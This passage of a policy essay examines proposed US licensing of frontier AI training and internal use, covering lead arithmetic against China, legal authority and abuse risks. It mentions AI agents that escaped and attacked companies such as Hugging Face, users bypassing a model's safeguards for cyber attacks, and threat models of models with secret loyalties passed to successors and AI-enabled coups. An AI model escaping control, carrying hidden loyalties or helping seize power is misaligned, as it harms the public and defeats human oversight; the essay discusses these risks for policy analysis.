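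Under a rule on internal use, a company would want to label as much of that use as possible "research" and keep the model in its sandbox. It could also distil the unapproved model into an approved one, so staff would get much of the new model's ability without using it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to regulate the feedback loop more directly, through legal speed limits on AI that improves AI (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One version is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the model be available to the public for at least 90 days first.

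Patel's amendment reverses the incentive to hide models, because a company that kept one private could not use it to build the next. But a company might rush to release a model it would otherwise have held back, just to start the 90 days. Requiring approval for release as well would address that. It would also make the release decision much more powerful, since a refusal would also stop the company from using the model in its own research.

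### What a delay costs the leader

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival. Each new generation of its models waits one month for approval, and the rival waits for nobody. The lead shrinks by a month per generation, so the two are level after six. In general, if L is the starting lead, d the developer's delay per generation and r the rival's, then after n generations:

lead = L − n × (d − r)

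| Developer's delay per generation | Rival's delay | After 2 generations | After 4 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | None | 5 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 1 month | None | 4 months ahead | 2 months ahead | Level |
| 1 month | Half a month | 5 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 1 month | 1 month | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
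| 2 months | None | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind | 6 months behind |
| 3 months | None | Level | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |

If each of the six generations takes six months to develop, plus the month's wait, the rival needs three and a half years to draw level. If development takes only three months, it needs two years. The delay also matters less if the developer can do other useful work during the review, such as preparing data for the next run.

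An American delay may slow a foreign rival even if the rival's government adopts no similar rules. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation of American models. Nobody knows how much of a rival's progress comes from such sources, but if half did, a one-month American delay might set the rival back about half a month, as in the third row.

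The table also assumes that both sides work at the same pace. If the leader's research ran 1.4 times as fast as its rival's, six months of work would produce 8.4 months of progress at the rival's pace. Even with a one-month wait, the rival would make only seven months of progress in the same period, so the lead would still grow. The rival would gain only if the wait exceeded 2.4 months. But a strict rule on internal use would also slow the leader's research, and its speed advantage could disappear.

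### The argument from foreign competition

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a technology think tank, responded to the Sanders–Casar bill the day its sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

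This is a serious argument even against a much milder rule. The American lead is a matter of months, and reviewing each generation of models would shorten it. If China overtook the United States, the most dangerous models would still exist, but in companies that American officials could not inspect, and American defenders would have weaker models to respond with. Amodei wants to slow down but accepts much of this argument. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

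How much delay the United States could afford depends on the size of its lead, and the estimates vary:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
- CAISI judged earlier in 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.
- Stanford's annual AI report, as MeriTalk (2026) relates, called the gap "effectively closed" in April, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead.

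A difference in scores of 2.7% could represent several months of work or almost none, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

The gap also depends on the task. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of tests for designing web pages and similar software, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while those models reached 28.5. In another test, they gained the ability to run any code on 20 of 41 targets on average, while K3 did so on none. For a rule aimed mainly at cyber attacks, the hacking results are more relevant than the web design results.

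All these tests used models that outsiders could obtain. American companies' private models may be further ahead, and Chinese companies may have private models too. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the figures in months measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. But a legislator needs to know how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader slowed down, which nobody can measure directly.

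With an average lead of seven months, a one-month review of each model generation would cause a real but gradual loss. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, if it lasted a year, could use up the whole lead before officials reviewed anything. ITIF's criticism is therefore much stronger against the pause than against the approval system that would follow.

### Chips, allies and agreements with China

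The United States can try to slow its rivals as well as its own companies. Representative Brian Mast, quoted by Sen. Banks's office (2026), called advanced chips the "keystone" of the American position. Amodei wants to keep export controls on them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that one bill restricting chip sales would speed up China's AI effort.

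Distillation may be easier to address than chip smuggling, and tilmanr and Schaeffer give it priority for that reason. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use, so delaying its release slows them while the developer's own research continues. The delay may therefore protect the lead over China, though it also widens the gap between the developer and the public.

Controls on chips could also discourage developers from moving abroad. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, and that only countries with certified regulation be allowed to import the chips. A company that left the United States to avoid approval would then face the same requirement in any country able to host its training runs.

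Few governments seem eager to join such a system. Forkast reports that all G20 members, including China, endorsed principles in September 2026 that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. An existing agency could still run an approval system, but the endorsement makes allies unlikely to copy one quickly.

An agreement with China would eliminate the disadvantage of delay if both sides kept it, as the fourth row of the table shows. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Amodei also favours coordination with China, and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline would only help the countries share information. To agree on limits, each country would need to check the other's training runs, and the technical methods for this are not ready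 to catch a government determined to cheat.

The race to build the most powerful models may also be less intense than the argument assumes. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services rather than reach artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people in every area. A country focused on spreading AI might gain more from cheap, widely used models than from being first. Chan also said that China's military and security agencies want AI for offensive purposes, so a lead in hacking would still matter.

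Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks why a country should expect to control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest between nations. An uncontrolled model would endanger its own country first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A lead built on such a model would be worth very little. This reply is weaker when the delayed model is safe, as most models waiting for approval probably would be.

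Security conditions might even protect the lead. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) points out that a rival country could steal a model from a poorly protected data centre during training. A theft could erase a seven-month lead in a day, whereas month-long reviews would take seven generations of models to erase it.

### Large companies and newcomers

Critics often say licensing protects the leading companies. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, opposed another federal proposal on the grounds that established developers might cope with licensing while start-ups fared much worse. Belfield, however, expects the burden of a high compute threshold to fall almost entirely on the largest companies.

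A newcomer would face the approval requirement just as it tried to join the established companies, and waiting would hurt it more than the fee. An established company can sell its previous model during a review, but a start-up whose only model is under review has to pay its staff from investors' money.

Some companies near the frontier are small by industry standards. The Chinese company Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025, yet CAISI (2026) thought its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable openly available model when it came out. An application costing $2 million would take about 2% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, compared with 0.01% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

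Anthropic's support for strict rules has made people suspicious. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If every developer slowed down equally, the leader would tend to stay ahead.

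Approval might not slow all developers equally. Officials would probably spend longest on the first model with a new ability, then review similar models faster because they would know what to look for. The leading developer would lose more time than the companies behind it, which would help competition but reduce the reward for being first.

### Benefits and defensive work

Delay also harms the people who would have used the model. ITIF expects more capable AI to speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Amodei cites his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

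When a review delays a safe model, the benefits users lose can exceed the review's other costs, even if the model is only a modest improvement. Suppose a safe model is worth $3 billion more to its users than the one it replaces over the six months before a newer model overtakes it. If a review delays its launch by one month without delaying the newer model, users lose about $500 million. That is nearly 17 times the $30 million that approval was worth per model on the starting assumptions in the discussion of stop orders. The figures are invented, but the potential for such losses is a reason to run reviews alongside a company's own testing. Requiring approval for training or internal use would cause this loss only if it delayed the eventual release.

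Models that the public cannot use may already be doing valuable work. After the government restricted Claude Mythos 5 in June, it let Anthropic restore access for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. These organizations can look for flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally good model.

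That head start is short. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A 30-day wait for approval would take up about a quarter of the time defenders have. Kimi K3's results suggest that the lead is longer in hacking than in other fields, but the model completed the 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts. An approval law could let vetted defenders start using a new model at once, under containment and monitoring, while officials reviewed wider use.

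## Legal authority for approval in the United States

No federal official has clear power to make an American developer wait for permission before it trains a model or uses it internally. LawAI surveyed the government's existing powers and concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new law. Some existing powers could support a partial system, but most of them depend on something crossing a border, a foreign interest in property, or harm to consumers. A model that stays inside an American company may involve none of these.

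### What existing powers could reach

The government has already used export controls on AI models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement by confidential letter to a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A model on its developer's own servers has not gone abroad, but the rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026) concludes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights of such a model would reach only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Other employees could continue to train and use the model.

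Even the power over foreign employees is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that "release" means handing over the technology itself, and that someone who types prompts into a model never sees its weights. Employees who work directly with the weights are a clearer case, but the rule on foreign nationals excludes object code, the form of a program that machines run and people can't read. A developer could argue that the exclusion should also cover weights, since people can't read them either.

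The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President regulate or prohibit dealings in property during a declared emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. The 2023 presidential order relied on this Act to plan identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, so the government could probably use it to regulate a foreign developer's training run on rented American chips. To regulate an American company's own run, the government would have to find a foreign interest, perhaps an investor's stake, and persuade a court that it was enough.

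Courts may also read the Act narrowly. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority added that even emergency statutes must clearly authorise powers this consequential. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the text decided the case, so the statement about emergency statutes is not binding.

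The Defense Production Act is a better legal basis for approving training runs because it requires no foreign connection. It lets the President demand information from industry and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The 2023 reporting rules relied on the first power. LawAI describes how the allocation power could become a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work. Either order could stop a wholly private training run, but no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

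In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the litigation risks of AI approval rules, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the Act too risky a legal basis. They argue that Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict products, and that model weights are hardly scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. LawAI thought a similar objection to the 2023 reporting rules was legally dubious. Both views could be right, since asking a company for information is much milder than withholding its chips. The allocation power is also poorly suited to regulating internal use, because by then the developer already has its chips and a finished model.

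The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*), and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)). The administration was still invoking the Act that October to increase fuel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026)). If the powers lapsed again, a licensing system based on them could end in the middle of a training run.

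A section of the Communications Act of 1934 might apply to an internal model because it covers machines. In a national emergency, the President can shut down or seize devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could help with navigation over more than five miles. LawAI thinks this could arguably include the computers in a data centre. But no President has used the power, and a court might well reject that reading.

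Congress could almost certainly pass a law regulating internal models. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress may ban marijuana that people grow at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole affects the national market. A model that speeds up commercial research has a more obvious effect on the economy. The constitutional objections to a new law are mostly about how it would work.

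### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a state could not shut down a newspaper as a nuisance for printing scandalous and defamatory articles. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it held that the government had not justified blocking publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers usually quote the test from a concurring opinion in that case, which is whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

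The government has rarely met such a standard. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal trial court stopped a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

Mark and Scher think courts could accept a licensing law that requires approval before a model is released, if the law set clear standards and included procedural safeguards. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which held that a film censorship board must decide quickly, obtain a prompt court ruling and prove that a film lacks constitutional protection. Most approval rules put the burden of proof on the developer instead. If *Freedman* applied in full, the government would have to prove quickly that it had grounds to refuse approval.

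The Court has been less strict about business licences. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), it struck down the city's licensing of sex shops and similar businesses because the rules did not guarantee a prompt decision. But three justices thought the city could leave it to the applicant to go to court, because a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong incentive to sue for one. Under their reasoning, licensing the developer would be easier to defend than approving each model.

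These rules matter only if a model counts as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software does, but lower courts have ruled on several kinds of code:

- *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) held that export licensing of an encryption program's source code, the version programmers read, was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.
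- *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though courts should also consider what the code does.
- *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at the program's function and not its message.
- *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) held that a program's trading instructions were not protected speech when customers were supposed to follow them mechanically.

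Mark and Scher conclude from such cases that courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which give instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect much of the text people produce with a model as the users' own speech. Blocking a release could therefore restrict users' speech even if the weights were not protected.

### Training and internal use as conduct

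A rule on training or internal use would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a rule on release, because it need not stop anyone from speaking to the public. Engineers who were refused permission for a run could still publish a paper about their methods. A court might apply *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld a conviction for burning a military draft card because the government had an important reason unrelated to the protester's message. Requirements to disconnect a training cluster from the internet or monitor its agents have a similar justification, since they would apply whatever opinions the model might express. An agent's commands to another company's server are text, but like the instructions in *Vartuli*, they are meant to produce an action rather than persuade a reader.

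Developers could respond with serious First Amendment arguments. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using pharmacy records to market drugs and treated creating information as speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it held that a state could not impose a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few newspapers. A developer could argue that it needs chips as a newspaper needs paper and ink. Employees also write and read with the model, so a complete ban on internal use would restrict some speech, though a rule covering only access to the systems that train later models would restrict very little.

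The reason for a refusal also matters. If officials refused a run because the model might explain how to make a biological weapon, a court could decide that they were regulating the content of speech. The government would then have to show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. It can sometimes do so, as in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think judges would find weapons risks more persuasive than the risk of losing control of AI, which might seem too abstract. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, and the government can now point to agents that escaped and attacked real companies, though the damage was far from catastrophic.

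Requiring developers to change a model is legally riskier than requiring them to contain it. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code sometimes caused them to give malicious responses in unrelated conversations. A government-ordered change to a model's training could likewise alter its output on other subjects, and a developer could call that censorship.

### Inspections and trade secrets

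The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. *New York v. Burger* (1987) applied an exception for closely regulated industries, upholding warrantless inspections of yards that dismantle vehicles because the law limited when, where and what officers could search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to extend the exception to hotels. It held that a hotel must have a chance to contest a demand for its guest records before the city punishes it for refusing.

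The Court said in that case that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. AI developers have no comparable history of regulation, so Congress would be unwise to rely on the exception. Requiring warrants would not be very burdensome. Under *Barlow's*, an inspector can get one by showing that the visit follows a neutral plan, without evidence that the company has done anything wrong. This would work for scheduled audits but not for an inspector who comes in every day. Congress could make daily access a condition of the licence, though a developer might challenge a condition that went further than safety required.

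Trade-secret law mostly limits what officials do with information after they get it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, in which case the government must pay if it takes them. Disclosing a company's data could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An approval law should therefore specify from the start what inspectors may copy and publish. Public records requests pose a smaller risk, because the Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that officials can withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and gives them under an assurance of privacy.

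### Clear instructions from Congress

A law that only told an agency to "ensure the safety of advanced AI" would probably not let it refuse training runs. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to make power companies shift generation away from coal, and that it lacked that authorisation. Mark and Scher have no doubt that courts would apply the same principle to AI approval, given the money at stake. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress left "internal deployment" undefined, a court could adopt a narrower meaning than the agency had used for years.

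Congress can still leave details to experts. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) upheld a telecommunications funding scheme because Congress had given the agency sufficient guidance about how much to raise and what to spend it on. An agency must justify its choices with evidence. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) held that the government had acted arbitrarily when it dropped a car-safety rule without adequately explaining why it had rejected airbags. An AI agency would similarly have to explain its compute thresholds and test scores, and to revise those thresholds and scores as training methods improved.

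Revising a rule through ordinary procedure is slow. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment and a second review of up to 90 days. Together these steps could take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Separate approval for the agency's information requests could take more than 200 days.

### Drafting choices that lower the risk

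Mark and Scher's main recommendation is that Congress grant the authority explicitly. For the rules considered here, the statute should name training and internal use, authorize the agency to refuse permission, and define which developers are covered. Congress could let the agency adjust the compute threshold within stated limits, so that a judge would not have to guess how much discretion Congress intended.

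They also want Congress to exempt the agency from the slowest parts of rulemaking. But public comment can expose mistakes, so removing it altogether would make a poorly reasoned rule more likely. A temporary rule that took effect immediately and was opened to comment afterwards would be safer. Commerce did something similar in October 2023, when it restricted two Nvidia chips within days of announcing the rule.

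To reduce the free-speech risk, the law should set clear criteria and short deadlines, provide quick access to the courts, and put the burden of proof on the government when it blocks a release. The FRONTIER Act's limits on early court review would be harder to defend for a release than for internal use. Mark and Scher suggest basing tests for dangerous text on companies' own safety frameworks, to show that the rule is narrow. This would help in court, but officials should not let companies weaken the legal standard by rewriting their frameworks. The law should specify when a developer gains a legal right to continue. Companies generally have a stronger claim to a hearing when the government withdraws a licence than when it refuses a first application.

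In his analysis for Lawfare, Smith focuses on making licensing workable rather than on surviving a lawsuit, but his design also has legal advantages. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. A law could add a fourth licence for high-risk internal use and keep the other requirements in force if a court strikes one down. Smith also describes a single deployment licence with conditions on earlier training, but this would make all the safety requirements depend on the permission most exposed to a free-speech challenge.

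## The danger of government control over unreleased AI

A law could satisfy the courts on all these points and still give officials a power they could misuse. If developers needed approval for training runs or internal use, officials would learn months before the public what the strongest models could do. They might be able to use those models first, and they could influence which company moved ahead.

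### What earlier approval adds

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April, uses it internally for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and releases it on 1 November. A 30-day release review would begin in early October. If internal use needed approval, officials would be testing the model around the end of April, five months earlier. If training needed approval, they would have the company's plans by the previous December, ten months before the release review.

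Advance knowledge is valuable even if officials never refuse an application. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared in early December 2026, after warnings about AI and encryption. The companies had been discussing the problem privately with the administration since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anyone who knew about the problem could have profited from both price movements.

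Reviewers also need access to a model to test it, often with its filters off. An intelligence agency could use the same access to attack foreign networks or search Americans' messages. In a similar case, the Washington Post reported in 2017 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems, had kept a flaw in Windows secret and used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft. The NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, and hackers used it to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

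If officials refuse to let a company release a model, the company loses revenue, but its researchers can keep working. If they refuse a training run or forbid staff to use a new model, the company also falls behind technically. Outsiders would also be less likely to notice unfair treatment, because an unreleased model has no customers to complain about a delay.

### Routes to abuse

The simplest abuse is favouritism. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. An official deciding on internal use could favour one company by reviewing its application in 14 days and a rival's in 90, then explain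 the delay by saying the rival's model was more complicated.

A government could also use its power of approval to punish critics. Carpenter and Ezell saw the need to keep a regulator's good opinion as an effect of approval, and that need would discourage a company from criticising the government or refusing a contract. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that without a shared standard each company has to negotiate alone, and that a company the government has just punished has little leverage to refuse its terms.

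Officials could also demand that models have a political slant. A presidential order against "woke AI" already sets ideological conditions for models that federal agencies buy. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly require every model to meet similar conditions before it can be released. If officials set these conditions before training, the slant would be in the weights before any outsider used the model, and outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

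The fourth route is secret military or surveillance use. Officials might approve a model on the understanding that the developer would also give them an unrestricted version. In the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim says outsiders wouldn't know if governments were using harmful capabilities that companies had built or tested.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the worst case. Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do these people's work, a small group might not need them. The paper identifies three ways this could happen. Leaders could build AI workforces that obey only them. Someone could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it helps build.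 Or a small group could have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

Government approval could reduce the danger of secret loyalties, because inspectors could look for them before a model started training its successors. This would be a strong reason to review internal use. But if only the developer and one agency had access to the model, approval would help create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Today's models can't replace an army or a civil service, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were too unreliable for anyone planning a coup to depend on. The argument is about models that may exist in a few years, but an approval system set up now could still be in force then.

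### The American record in 2026

The first confrontation of the year was over a military contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions beyond those already in law. According to HSF Kramer, the government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier out of defence work. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day later.

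The government had a reasonable argument that elected leaders, and not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the security argument and voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

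In June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". RUSI notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use as well as sales. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't tell which customers were US citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

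The government's reason for the controls was that users could reportedly bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyber attacks. Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to HSF Kramer, officials had previewed the model before launch, so they had already had a chance to object. The government let a small group of vetted users back into Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

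The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that nobody could rule out retaliation, because the government was also fighting Anthropic in court and had published no standard for such decisions. The public evidence supports that objection better than it supports an accusation of retaliation.

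On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Officials had only requested the limit, citing security reasons, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The officials lifted the limit on 8 July.

The framework that was supposed to make these reviews regular is still secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a seven-page document dated 31 July. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the non-profit sued for the document on 1 September and also asked which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. On 30 October the government withheld all 60 pages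 it had found, citing exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and show attackers what officials look for. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its publication, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The rules also matter to competitors. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports a leaked exemption that would help some developers more than others.

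Intelligence officials meanwhile gained influence. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

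### The NSA's reported request

A request that became public on 3 December is the closest the government has come to controlling AI companies' internal work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to stop this research, with any further work going to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. No release was at stake, as the companies had found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

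According to VandeHei, the government acted because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei thought the government had acted sensibly. He could not establish whether every company paused. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

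On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses and promptly reported them. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models. They didn't mention a request or announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). So outsiders can't tell whether the government restricted the research at all.

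PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on 2 December the agency publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption, citing what AI companies had told it. VandeHei says the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. But the agency, which breaks codes, had known about the companies' progress for months before the public did, and no published rule sets out what it could do with the information in the meantime.

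### China's registration system

China shows how easily a security review can extend to political opinion. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state.

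A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of core socialist values, including calling for subversion of the state and damaging the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, individual rights and reliability. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of at least 500, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every political question. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials also questioned companies' models directly, including about Xi Jinping.

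This review widened only partly from security to ideology, because officials already had political concerns and the word "security" was broad enough to include them. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) describes control of information as a central goal of China's AI rules from the beginning. The phrase about influencing public opinion comes from a 2018 rule on online services, written before chatbots were common. The bigger change was in procedure, as a filing requirement became, in practice, a requirement to get permission before launch.

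American courts would be much more likely than Chinese ones to strike down a political test. But they would need to know about it, and a company might comply with an informal demand instead of suing. China's experience is also weaker evidence about internal models, because the 2023 measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

### Leaving the power with companies

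If the government had no say before release, a few executives would decide what to do with the same models. Davidson and colleagues also consider company leaders possible plotters, and a fast private research loop could give one company a long lead. Employees of two or three companies were the first to learn of weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses, but a less responsible company might have sold or used the information.

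The administration's main answer has been self-regulation. The one-page White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September relies on outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the president called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. No court can enforce it, but officials can use it to press companies, as Clayton did in December when he cited it in a call for them to act responsibly.

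A government already has police, prisons and an army, so it could do more damage than a company with the same model. But a government also answers to voters, judges and a legislature, while a company answers mainly to its owners. In the Pentagon dispute, a private company resisted mass surveillance, which many people would welcome, but a company with worse motives could use the same power to help a politician it favoured.

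An approval law makes abuse less likely if several institutions can see the model and the decisions about it. If only one agency under the president's control can see them, the law mostly moves the danger from the company to the state, and may combine the two dangers if the company and the state cooperate.

### Safeguards tested against the record

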